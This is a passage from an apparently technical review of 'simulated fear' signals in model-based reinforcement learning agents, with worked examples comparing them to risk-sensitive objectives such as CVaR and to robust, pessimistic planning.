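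Neither study measured fear, and both made a good outcome worse instead of introducing a danger. They still make it doubtful that a neural agent "sees at once" that a corridor has become unsafe. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), an agent needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to one change in how a real model car handled, and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the real one. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors its prediction error and discards stale experience when it detects a change. This could speed up the correction, but *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that some of the discarded data might still be useful.

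### When the danger has gone

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied the opposite problem, avoidance that outlasts its cause. The agents were model-free and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly. In one grid world, a large reward lay behind a lava-lined corridor, and a reward 15% as large lay the same distance away along an open route. Ordinary agents chose the risky route 73% of the time, while agents penalized heavily whenever a threat was in view never chose it. In a second world, a tile on the short route to the goal gave a shock, and agents learned to take a long detour.

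Prasad then removed the penalty or the shock and continued training five agents in each world. In both worlds, the agents chose the feared route 20% of the time on average, with a 95% confidence interval of ±39 percentage points. These figures would result if one agent in five recovered completely and the other four did not recover at all.

The avoiding agents did not recover because they never went back, so they could not learn that the route had changed. Slow learning does not explain this. Other agents had learned to linger on a tile that gave a repeated "drug" reward, and they stopped once Prasad removed it.

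Graded exposure worked much better. Prasad penalized the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero over further training. In tests without the penalty, agents chose the feared route 93% of the time in the lava world (15 agents, ±13 points) and 90% in the shock world (10 agents, ±20 points). A bonus for reaching the feared route had failed because the agents avoided that route and never received the bonus.

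These results show a weakness of model-free learning, but they don't show that simulation would fix it, because Prasad did not test a model-based agent. An agent that avoids a tile collects no new data about it, so its world model would keep predicting the shock. The model would help only if it were updated some other way, for example if a person corrected it or the agent could see from a distance that the tile was gone.

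Simulated fear could even make the problem harder to notice. The formula weights the shock by the probability that the agent will walk into it, which is close to zero once the agent has learned the detour. The low fear signal would accurately reflect the agent's present danger, but it would hide an outdated belief that still controls the agent's route.

### Dangers that rollouts miss

A danger can be in the model and still not appear in any rollout. If rollouts were independent, an event with a probability of 0.01 per rollout would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 rollouts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). An event with a probability of 0.001 per rollout would have a 26% chance of appearing at least once in 300, and the agent would need about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

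The 2016 agent's rollouts are not independent, but its search can still miss a path, as it did in the cliff task when it ran too few rollouts. Any path it finds gets its full modelled probability, so when the search finds a danger only some of the time, the fear signal switches between zero and roughly the right strength.

Repeated searches reduce this problem. If the search at each decision has a 37% chance of missing the danger, five independent searches all miss it only 0.7% of the time. A designer could therefore display the strongest fear from the last five decisions, although the signal would then stay high for several decisions after the danger had passed.

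More rollouts do not help with a danger beyond the search horizon. Suppose the corridor's last step gives a reward of −10 with probability 0.1, and the stored values have settled at −1 in every state. A four-step rollout from state 1 ends in state 5, which also has a value of −1, so the TD error is zero and there is no fear. One step later, the rollout includes the last step and fear jumps to 0.1 × (−10 + 1) = −0.9. The stored value of −1 already included the expected loss at state 1. The first rollout included it too, through the value of state 5, but the TD formula canceled it by subtracting the equal value of state 1.

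Longer rollouts can reveal more distant dangers but depend more on the model's accuracy. If the model underestimates the probability of each of four steps toward a cliff by 10%, the path gets 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the correct weight, and fear is about a third too weak. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a system optimizing its actions against a model can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In Zhao, Liu and colleagues' *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), several language models caught far fewer risky cases beyond the first predicted step, even where overall accuracy held up.

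Stored values can also contain such errors if the agent computes them from the same model. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that prediction errors can make a stored safety value overconfident in unsafe regions. It proposes estimating the errors from live observations and adjusting the value. Another remedy is pessimism, which lowers predictions where the model may be wrong.

Neither kind of signal can reveal a danger that the agent has no way to represent. If the agent relies on raw counts, neither can reveal a danger it has never met. Yet 100 safe trips are weak evidence of safety, because a route with a 3% risk of disaster on each trip would produce that record about 5% of the time. Moerland and colleagues suggest that a learned function might let an agent anticipate events it has never seen by generalizing from similar ones. A neural model can also forget a danger it has learned. *Continual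 Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites a comparison in which DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, substantially forgot Atari games it had learned earlier.

### Simulating disasters more often than they happen

An agent can find rare disasters sooner by simulating them more often than they would occur. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that people do something similar. They consider a choice with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10⁹ units of value, where every other outcome gains or loses at most 1 unit. The risk makes the choice worth about −1,000 units on average, but someone who imagined outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have a 50% chance of considering the disaster.

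Their alternative draws each outcome with a probability proportional to

p(outcome) × |utility − expected utility|

and then gives extreme outcomes less weight in the average to compensate. Because the expected utility is what the person is trying to estimate, the researchers replace it with a rough guess, such as zero or the average result of similar past decisions. A single draw then includes the one-in-a-million disaster more than 99.8% of the time.

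The formula above is the product that defines simulated hope and fear, except for the sign. If V equals the expected utility, an agent that sampled this way would most often simulate the outcomes that determine its hope and fear.

The drawback is that the estimate is biased when the number of draws is small. With a single draw, the weights cancel out, and the estimate is the utility of the outcome drawn. In the paper's example of Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, one draw almost always gives −10⁹, although the true average is about a sixth of that. In the one-in-a-million case, the estimate would be a million times too large until an ordinary outcome was drawn, which would take about 1,000 draws on average if ordinary outcomes had a utility of 1. The person would correctly refuse both gambles after one draw, but the estimate would be useless as a measure of how dangerous they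 are.

People's judgements show a similar bias. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, from headaches to murder. They analysed answers from the 78 who passed attention checks. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency (a rank correlation of 0.46). They overestimated the number of murders by a factor of 159.

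An agent with a table of probabilities can avoid this bias by oversampling only to find dangerous paths, then weighting those paths by their modelled probabilities. This is harder with a neural model that generates possible futures without giving the probability of each. The agent also needs some idea of where the extreme outcomes are before it simulates them. Lieder and colleagues propose that memory provides this, because extreme experiences leave stronger traces. Stored information therefore guides the simulation, and the agent cannot find a disaster that is missing from both its memory and its model.

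### Danger and news of danger

Even a perfect search through a perfect model would leave the problem that a fully expected harm causes no fear, because the formula measures F against V. The effect on tracking depends on how much of the danger V already includes. Suppose a step that was always harmless now causes a loss of L with probability p. When the model has registered this but V is still 0, fear is −pL, which is exactly the expected harm. As V falls toward −pL, fear shrinks to its settled level of −p(1 − p)L. For a loss of 10:

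| Probability of harm | Fear when the news arrives | Stored value once settled | Fear once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.099 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| 0.9 | −9 | −9 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The share of fear that disappears equals the probability of harm. Fear of a one-in-a-hundred accident hardly fades, so F can remain a useful signal of rare disasters in a familiar world. Fear of a likely harm spikes and then mostly vanishes, although the harm is as likely as before. F tracks danger that V does not yet account for.

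The 2016 design suppresses even this spike, because prioritized sweeping updates V before the agent next computes its emotions. But when harm is certain, as in the corridor, the formula produces fear only when V lags behind the model.

When the model estimates probabilities by counting outcomes, fear can shrink while the estimated risk is still rising. Suppose that after 90 safe trips, every further trip ends in a loss of 10, and that V is kept up to date with the model. Fear grows until the 90th bad trip, when the estimated risk is 50% and F is −2.5. It then shrinks, and by the 810th bad trip, when the estimated risk is 90%, F is −0.9. V falls toward −10 throughout.

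V therefore tracks true danger better for likely harms, and F does better for rare harms that a good average would hide. Showing both would cover more cases than either alone, but not all of them, because the average can also hide a likely harm when the agent expects a large reward.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) compared simulation with learned danger estimates in simulated robot arms. The arms ran on vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arms often completed their tasks unsafely, for example by knocking other objects or tilting what they carried.

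Bolla added a safety filter that tested the next half-second of movement in an exact copy of the simulator. If the copy predicted a violation, the filter tested 15 alternatives and chose the one with the fewest violations. If none was safe, it also tried two escape moves that lifted the arm. Across two sets of benchmark tasks, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points.

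For comparison, Bolla trained six networks, called critics, to predict violations without running the simulator. Each critic was scored by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is chance. Five critics took both the robot's situation and the proposed movement as input, and scored between 0.778 and 0.864. The sixth took only the situation and scored 0.864.

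This is a problem for the claim that fear needs simulation. F(s) describes how threatening the agent's situation is, and here a number computed from the situation alone detected danger as well as any critic that also used the planned movement. But the critics learned from the simulator's outputs, so simulation was still necessary in training.

Choosing a safe movement was much harder. When the critics had to rank 16 possible movements from the same situation, their scores fell to between 0.551 and 0.560. Learned world models did little or no better. A model of object positions scored 0.571, and one based on image features scored 0.46 and 0.45 on two sets of tasks. Only the exact simulator was reliable, but it also defined the correct answers. The critics had few examples from which to learn the distinction, since only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe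 movements.

An inexact simulation can still detect unsafe plans. When Bolla shifted the object positions by a median of 2.35 mm, the simulator detected them with an AUROC of 0.95, but its rate of picking a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%, where chance was 28%. For the main policy tested, detecting unsafe plans may also be more valuable than choosing among alternatives. Trying only the two escape moves whenever the plan looked unsafe came within 0.8 points of the full filter on one set of tasks and within 3.5 on another.

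The test covered only the next half second, so it doesn't show how the methods compare for danger further ahead. Simulation was also slow. When the plan looked unsafe, the check took 5 to 8 seconds on average, while the robot moved for only a quarter of a second per decision.

An agent might do best by switching between stored and simulated estimates. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026), a review of safe learning in animals and machines, describes accounts in which model-free and model-based systems compete to control behaviour based on their uncertainty or reliability. An artificial agent could similarly rely on rollouts after a change that its model predicts well, and on stored values when its recent simulations have been wrong.

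### An experiment that would decide

A test could use a small grid world in which the researchers know every probability and can calculate the true risk from each state under the agent's current policy. They would compute four signals from the same agent's experience: V(s), a stored return distribution, simulated fear from a limited number of rollouts, and simulated fear from every possible path. The last two would differ only in how many paths they search, so the gap between them would show how much danger the limited rollouts miss.

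The stored distribution should be updated between steps with the same world model and as much computation as the rollouts use. Otherwise, better results from simulated fear might only show that world models are useful. The comparison must also separate the benefit of simulating from the benefit of keeping the spread of outcomes, as the two-by-two table of signals shows.

The researchers would then change the environment. They could add one danger on the agent's usual route and another that the agent experiences only in a closed zone, as in the two-exit test. They could also remove a danger that the agent has learned to avoid. The probability of harm should range from 1 in 1,000 to certainty, because the formula predicts opposite results at those two extremes.

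For each signal, the researchers would measure how closely it correlates with true risk, how many steps it takes to move halfway to its correct new value, and its false alarm rate when its threshold is set to catch 90% of harms. They would also check whether the event that simulated fear identifies contributes the most to the expected harm.

The formulas suggest that simulated fear will track danger best soon after a change, provided that the model learns quickly and V lags behind. It should do worst when harm is likely and familiar. If the stored distribution tracks danger equally well even after sudden changes, the main reason to use rollouts as a danger signal would be that they can identify the harmful event.

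## How does simulated fear relate to risk-sensitive reinforcement learning?

Simulated fear is a measurement that doesn't influence the 2016 agent's choices, so the agent can register strong fear of a gamble and still accept it. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the designer influences those choices by changing what the agent maximizes, so that a wide spread of outcomes, or a small chance of a very bad one, counts against an action.

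An agent's simulated fear can grow without making it avoid risk. Broekens and Baarslag's simulated gamblers had a risk-seeking objective and kept gambling as their fear grew. Broekens later described fear as a signal that behaviour will need to adapt, but the size of F(s) does not determine how behaviour adapts.

A designer could make an agent risk-sensitive by adding an action's fear to its Q-value. For example, the agent might choose between a sure 0.2 and the earlier gamble of +2, 0 and −8 (probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), which has an average of 0.4 and a fear of −0.84. The gamble scores 0.4 − 0.84 = −0.44, so the agent takes the sure 0.2. But if the world model splits the −8 outcome across ten states, fear shrinks to −0.12, the score rises to 0.28, and the agent gambles even though the risk is the same. The flaw that makes the signal misleading would then also make the agent take more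 risk.

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* describes another way for fear to control choices. A separate fear-learning system pushes the agent toward caution, and its influence depends on how uncertain outcomes are. In simulations, this made exploration safer without slowing learning much. The agent learns this fear rather than deriving it from rollouts.

### Three ways to mark down a gamble

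The oldest approach subtracts a penalty for variance:

score = E[G] − λ × Var[G]

G is the return, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gamble's variance is 0.6 × 2² + 0.1 × 8² − 0.4² = 8.64. With λ = 0.1, its score is 0.4 − 0.864 = −0.46, so the agent prefers the sure 0.2. Any λ above about 0.023 gives the same preference.

Mahajan and Seymour object that a variance penalty makes good and bad surprises equally undesirable. The gamble's mirror image gives −1.2 with probability 0.6, 0.8 with probability 0.3 and 8.8 with probability 0.1. It has the same average and variance, so it also scores −0.46, although its worst outcome is a loss of 1.2 rather than 8. The penalty also depends on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times larger, the average would be 4 and the variance 864, so the score would fall to −82.4.

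A second approach changes how the agent learns. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, restate a rule that Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, in which good and bad TD errors have different weights:

V ← V + η × (1 − κ) × δ if δ is positive or zero

V ← V + η × (1 + κ) × δ if δ is negative

Here δ is the TD error, η is the learning rate, and κ runs from −1 to 1, where positive values make the agent cautious. V settles where the weighted errors cancel. For the gamble with κ = 0.5, that is V = −1, where the good errors contribute 0.5 × (0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 1) = 1.05 and the bad one 1.5 × 0.1 × 7 = 1.05. At κ = 1 the agent ignores good errors and V falls to −8, the worst outcome, much like the value that made the robot Maggie afraid of Alvaro.

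Mihatsch and Neuneier wanted a substitute for exponential utility, an older objective that scores a gamble as (1/β) log E[exp(βG)] with a negative β. With β = −0.2, the gamble scores −0.90. When outcomes are normally distributed, this objective equals the mean minus a variance penalty with λ = −β/2, but that formula would give −0.46 here because it misses the long tail of bad outcomes. Exponential utility is hard to learn without a model because the agent cannot estimate the logarithm of an average from one outcome at a time. Delétang and colleagues replaced the abrupt switch between the two weights with a smooth one and proved that V then converges to exactly the exponential utility when outcomes are normally distributed. When they drew outcomes uniformly from an interval, the estimates were biased.

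Learning at different rates from positive and negative errors remains a common way to model human choices, as in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026). *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) generalizes the idea by passing the TD error through a nonlinear function, which in effect distorts both the rewards and their probabilities. All these rules sort TD errors by sign, as simulated hope and fear do, but they fold the negative errors into V, while simulated fear stores them separately.

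The third approach is conditional value at risk, the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases. When outcomes are discrete, the cut-off can fall in the middle of one, so the exact definition is

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) × E[(b − G)⁺] }

where (b − G)⁺ is the shortfall below b, or zero if there is none. For the gamble at α = 0.2, the best b is 0, and the result is −(1/0.2) × 0.1 × 8 = −4. Counting directly gives the same answer: the worst 20% of cases consists of the 10% that lose 8 and another 10% that get nothing.

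| Objective | Gamble | Mirror image | Sure 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Average − 0.1 × variance** | −0.46 | −0.46 | 0.2 |
| **Unequal learning, κ = 0.5** | −1.00 | −0.47 | 0.2 |
| **CVaR, α = 0.2** | −4.00 | −1.20 | 0.2 |

All three cautious agents turn down both gambles. CVaR separates them most clearly, and multiplying every reward by ten would also multiply CVaR by ten.

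### CVaR as a measure of fear

Subtracting the ordinary state value from CVaR gives a signal that resembles fear. For the gamble, this signal is −4 − 0.4 = −4.4. Adding a constant to every outcome leaves the signal unchanged, as it does F. Dividing the loss of 8 among ten states also leaves the signal unchanged.

The new signal, CVaR minus V, can also distinguish a threat from a missed opportunity. Simulated fear was the same for a 1% risk of losing 100 and a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100. With α = 0.2 again, the new signal is −5 − (−1) = −4 for the risk and 0 − 1 = −1 for the ticket.

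It does not solve the problem of the certain harm. The table shows an agent that loses 8 with probability p and otherwise gets nothing:

| p | Simulated fear | CVaR − V | CVaR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | −0.72 | −3.2 | −4 |
| **0.2** | −1.28 | −6.4 | −8 |
| **0.5** | −2.00 | −4.0 | −8 |
| **0.9** | −0.72 | −0.8 | −8 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | −8 |

The gap between CVaR and V is widest when p, the probability of the bad outcome, equals α, here 20%. As p rises further, the gap shrinks because V falls toward CVaR. CVaR alone stays at −8, but it depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rewards. It also cannot distinguish a 20% risk from a certainty, since either one fills the worst 20% of cases.

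If an agent learns V cautiously and then computes simulated fear from it, the fear is weaker, because a lower V shrinks the TD error of a loss. With κ = 0.5, the gamble's stored value is −1, so the loss of 8 has a TD error of only −7. Fear weakens from −0.84 to −0.70, while hope nearly doubles, from 0.96 to 1.80. If the agent stored the CVaR of −4 instead, fear would be −0.40 and hope 3.60, so the most risk-averse agent would look the most hopeful. A designer who wants both cautious choices and a readable fear signal should therefore store the ordinary average separately.

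### Plans that the agent abandons

Risk aversion causes a further problem when an agent makes several decisions in a row. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) illustrates it with two choices. In state A, going right gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. In B, going right always gives a reward of 0, while going left gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The agent maximizes CVaR with α = 0.1.

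From A, the plan to go left in B has a 1% chance of −2, a 9% chance of 1 and a 90% chance of 2, so the worst tenth of cases averages 0.7. With the plan to go right in B, the worst tenth averages 0. The agent therefore sets off intending to go left. Once it is in B, however, the worst tenth of cases for going left averages −2, while the worst tenth for going right still averages 0, so it abandons the plan. It does this even though nothing unforeseen has happened, because it is now applying the same α to a smaller set of futures.

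Gagne and Dayan call this the fixed version of CVaR, and compare it with two versions that avoid the inconsistency. A precommitted agent evaluates all outcomes from the starting point. Seen from A, the cases that reach B are exactly the worst tenth, so the agent raises α from 0.1 to 1 in B, maximizes the ordinary average and goes left as planned. A nested agent works backward from the end, applying CVaR at each stage to the CVaR of the next stage, so in A it already plans to go right in B.

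Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend the example so that every action in B also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in −5, through two further unlucky steps. The chance from A is only 1 in 10,000, but because each stage is valued by its own worst tenth of outcomes, the agent at A treats the −5 as if it were certain and prefers a certain loss of 4.

Their companion paper, *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), shows how this builds up. In one example, four successive stages each give a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The CVaR of the total at α = 0.1 is about +0.88. Nested CVaR values each stage at −1, for a total of −4, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. In another example, an agent has a 5% chance of dying at each step on the way to a reward. At α = 0.1, nesting raises the 5% to 50%, so a reward ten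 steps away keeps 0.1% of its value, though the agent has a 60% chance of surviving to collect it.

The precommitted agent becomes more cautious after good luck. In a grid with a lava pit along the bottom, it takes a risky route early on and, after surviving, keeps farther from the pit. This caution follows correctly from the original commitment, although it resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that luck must run out.

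Nested agents can be less cautious than precommitted ones. In *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) studied a game in which a player earns money by pumping up a virtual balloon and loses it all if the balloon bursts. The game continues only after good luck, so the precommitted player's α keeps falling. If both players start with an α of 0.5, and each pump earns 1 and has a 10% chance of bursting the balloon, the precommitted player stops after three pumps and the nested player after four or five.

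### Are people risk-averse in this sense?

Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in the two-step task, a standard experiment on planning. In each of 200 rounds, a participant picks one of two symbols, which leads to one of two further choices 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The second choice wins with a probability that drifts over time. Gagne and Dayan fitted two models to each person's choices, one that maximizes CVaR and one that maximizes the average.

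The CVaR model fitted slightly better, with a mean BIC of 368.8 against 371.5 for the average-based model (BIC measures misfit and penalizes extra parameters). It fitted better for only 40.2% of participants, but for many of them the improvement was large, and many had an α below 0.2. The average-based model explained the same people's behaviour as slow learning and a habit of repeating earlier choices. Under the CVaR model, they stay with a disappointing option because they know the alternative less well.

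The finding is limited because the spread in the model represents uncertainty about the odds, so the finding cannot separate dislike of risk from dislike of the unfamiliar. The task is also too simple to distinguish the fixed, precommitted and nested versions, and it measured choices rather than fear.

### Avoidance and worry as good planning

Gagne and Dayan (2022), in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*, applied the same mathematics to anxiety. The title of their 2020 conference paper describes avoidance and pathological worry as "optimal policies and optimal offline planning" for people with exaggerated risk preferences. On this view, an anxious person may be calculating correctly with a very small α.

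A small α explains avoidance directly, because it makes detours and early retreat the best policy. According to Mahajan and Seymour, explaining worry also requires prioritized replay, in which an agent with time to spare goes over possible events in its model, starting with those whose review would most improve its later decisions.

The gamble shows why such an agent would dwell on threats. If it discovers that the loss is 9 and not 8, the average falls by 0.1, but CVaR at α = 0.2 falls by 0.5, five times as much. If it discovers that the prize is 3 and not 2, CVaR does not change, because the prize lies outside the worst 20% of cases. Thinking about good outcomes is therefore wasted effort for such an agent. The sampling rule of Lieder and colleagues, by contrast, favours extreme outcomes of both kinds, so it would produce daydreams as well as worries.

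Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, found in two independent samples that people with lower CVaR estimates tended to ruminate more. This is some evidence linking risk aversion to repetitive thought, but they did not test whether replay is the mechanism.

Other explanations predict similar behaviour. Mahajan and Seymour ask whether a patient has an abnormal objective or pursues a normal one with a poor rule of thumb. A person might also believe the world is more dangerous than it is. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* fitted a nested-CVaR model to mice exploring an unfamiliar object and could not separate strong risk aversion from a pessimistic estimate of the hazard. The two are hard to separate even in principle, because a CVaR equals the ordinary average under a suitably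 pessimistic model.

### Which version should fear follow?

The two-choice example allows a comparison. An ordinary agent that maximizes the average goes right in A and left in B, with state values of 1.87 and 0.7. Subtracting these values from each version of CVaR at α = 0.1 gives three possible fear signals for that agent:

| Signal | In A | After the bad luck of reaching B |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed CVaR − V** | −1.17 | −2.70 |
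| **Precommitted CVaR − V** | −1.17 | 0 |
| **Nested CVaR − V** | −3.87 | −2.70 |
| **Simulated fear** | −0.12 | −0.27 |

Of the fixed, nested and precommitted signals, only the fixed one rises when the agent reaches the worse state. Simulated fear rises too, and both are computed afresh in every state. The nested signal is strongest before anything has gone wrong. The precommitted signal drops to zero just as the loss of 2 becomes ten times more likely, because CVaR at α = 1 is the average.

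The fixed version therefore seems the best choice for a warning. Its inconsistency is a problem for a planner, which has to carry out its own plans, but not for a signal that doesn't affect the agent's actions. A supervisor wants to know how bad things could get from the current state, regardless of what the agent estimated at the start.

If the signal is meant to explain the agent's behaviour, it should use the version of CVaR the agent plans with. Gagne and Dayan simulated agents in a grid where the reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into lava. At α = 0.18, the nested agent quits at the start. The fixed version of CVaR favours setting off from there, so a signal based on it would not explain why the agent quit. The precommitted agent keeps heading for the goal even from the row beside the lava, where an agent starting fresh with the same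 α would turn back. Its objective gives that danger less weight than a warning should, so a robot of this kind might need one signal for warnings and another for explanations.

### Risk-averse planning with rollouts

Several model-based agents already use simulated futures to make cautious choices. *Risk-Aware Model-Based Control* describes an agent that samples many rollouts of a learned model for each sequence of actions, fits a bell curve to their total rewards and chooses the sequence with the best CVaR. The bell curve keeps the calculation simple but discards the shape of the tail. The agent would assign both the gamble and its mirror image a CVaR of about −3.7 at α = 0.2, although the true values are −4 and −1.2.

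Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, avoid this by changing the tree search. For each action, their search stores a distribution of results instead of an average, and it selects the action with the best CVaR plus an exploration bonus. They tested it on five problems in which the action with the best average result differs from the one with the safest tail, such as a maze with a short path past a guard. The new search had better tail results and fewer catastrophes than average-based searches, which remained competitive on average reward. They also proved that the expected error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rollouts. However, errors from compressing the distributions can grow in proportion to 1/α, so more cautious agents, which use a smaller α, need to store their distributions in more detail.

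These results do not yet show that the method works with learned models, a question Trinh and colleagues leave to future work. They also scored the search's choices by the CVaR of the whole return, although the search plans with nested CVaR. They cite a 2025 method by Zuyuan Zhang, Arnob Ghosh and Tian Lan that keeps reward and danger separate, maximizing average reward subject to a limit on the CVaR of total cost.

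Other recent planners apply CVaR in different places. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to the whole return, as a precommitted agent does. Its agent keeps a running budget, the b in the definition of CVaR, in its state so that its decisions can depend on how well things have gone so far. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to each step's cost and averages the rest in the usual way. Existing planners can use this method without changes to their algorithms, but it can underestimate the danger when one bad step tends to lead to another.

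*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses CVaR to train a motion planner on two futures per scene, generated by a world model that searches for dangerous outcomes. If the worse future has a probability p below α, it gets a weight of p/α. At α = 0.1, a 2% risk therefore makes up 20% of the training signal, enough to keep the more likely future from obscuring it. Simulated fear gives the same future a weight of only 2%, which correctly reflects how likely the harm is but may be too little to change what the agent does.

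## How does simulated fear relate to pessimistic reinforcement learning?

A risk-averse agent accepts the probabilities in its world model but gives more weight to bad outcomes, whereas a pessimistic agent plans as though bad outcomes were more likely than it estimates. Its pessimism may be about the environment, its own later choices or its own knowledge. Simulated fear is not pessimistic in any of these ways, because it uses the model's best-guess probabilities and the agent's actual policy.

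### A worse world

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent does not commit to one world model. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes how a designer can use limited data to draw up an uncertainty set, which contains every model that the data leave plausible. The set might include all transition probabilities within a confidence interval around the observed averages. The agent then chooses the policy that does best against the worst model in the set:

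max over π of [ min over P in the set of the expected return of π under P ]

The earlier gamble has outcomes of +2, 0 and −8, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the probability of −8 could be as high as 0.3, with the extra 0.2 taken from the probability of +2, the worst model gives an expected return of 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.3 × 8 = −1.6, compared with 0.4 under the best guess. A robust agent therefore prefers the sure 0.2. If the agent's set of possible models has a 95% chance of containing the true model, its true expected return has at least a 95% chance of matching or beating the worst case it planned for.

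Finding the worst model can be very hard. Grand-Clément shows that for some uncertainty sets, even evaluating a single fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Designers usually avoid this by letting the worst case vary separately in each state, but then every state can go wrong at once. If each of four steps toward a cliff has an estimated probability of 10%, and the set allows 20%, the worst model doubles all four and makes the fall 16 times as likely. Four separate estimates would rarely all be that wrong in the same direction.

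Heger's minimax Q-learning, a 1994 method described in *SQT* (2024), is more extreme because it ignores probabilities and considers only the worst outcome. It uses the same rule that made the robot Maggie permanently afraid of Alvaro, but states it in costs rather than rewards.

Robust values would not automatically make simulated fear more cautious. Like the risk-averse values considered earlier, they lower V and so weaken fear, while a worst-case probability strengthens it:

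| Probability of −8 | V | TD error | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, 0.1 | Best guess, 0.4 | −8.4 | −0.84 |
| Best guess, 0.1 | Worst case, −1.6 | −6.4 | −0.64 |
| Worst case, 0.3 | Worst case, −1.6 | −6.4 | −1.92 |
| Worst case, 0.3 | Best guess, 0.4 | −8.4 | −2.52 |

A designer who wants a cautious warning should therefore use the worst-case probability and leave V alone.

### CVaR as a limited adversary

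Risk aversion and pessimism about the world can produce exactly the same number. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proved that the CVaR of an agent's total return equals its ordinary average under the worst model that a limited adversary could choose. For a single gamble, the adversary may multiply the probability of each outcome by anything from 0 to 1/α, provided that the probabilities still add up to 1. At α = 0.2, the largest multiplier is 5:

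| Outcome | Best guess | Multiplier | Adversary's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| +2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The average is now 0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × 0 = −4, which is the gamble's CVaR. So someone who sees an agent refuse the gamble cannot tell whether it dislikes bad outcomes or overestimates their probability.

Exponential utility, the older risk-averse objective, has a similar interpretation. Grand-Clément shows that the adversary in this case can distort the probabilities without a fixed limit, but incurs a penalty that grows with the distortion. When β = −0.2, which gave the gamble a score of −0.90, the adversary raises the probability of losing 8 from 10% to about 41%.

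Over several steps, the product of the multipliers along a path must not exceed 1/α. Chow and colleagues explain that the adversary has to split this budget along the path, so the worst outcome cannot happen at every step. This explains the odd behaviour of the precommitted agent in Gagne and Dayan's two-choice example, where α was 0.1. The adversary raises the chance of reaching state B from 0.1 to 1, which uses up its budget of 10 and leaves it unable to distort anything in B. The agent therefore maximizes the ordinary average there.

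Nested CVaR gives the adversary a new budget at every step. In the earlier four-stage example, the adversary can therefore apply its multiplier of 10 at every stage, which makes the 1-in-10,000 disaster certain.

The shared budget can also cause needless caution. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) examines paths so lucky that the adversary gives them a probability of zero. Under Chow and colleagues' method, an agent on such a path plans as though every later step will lead to the worst possible state. The 2021 method replaces this plan with the one that has the best average result without worsening the CVaR.

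### Doubting one's own later choices

An agent can trust its model of the world and still expect to act badly in it. Gaskett proposed a rule in 2003 that values the next state by mixing the best and worst actions available there:

Q_w(s,a) = r + γ × average over s′ of [ w × max Q_w(s′,a′) + (1 − w) × min Q_w(s′,a′) ]

At w = 1, the agent expects to take the best action at every later step, as in ordinary Q-learning, while at w = 0 it expects to take the worst. Authors differ on whether the weight applies to the best or the worst action. Mahajan and Seymour apply it to the worst action and call it β, so their β = 0.4 is the same as w = 0.6.

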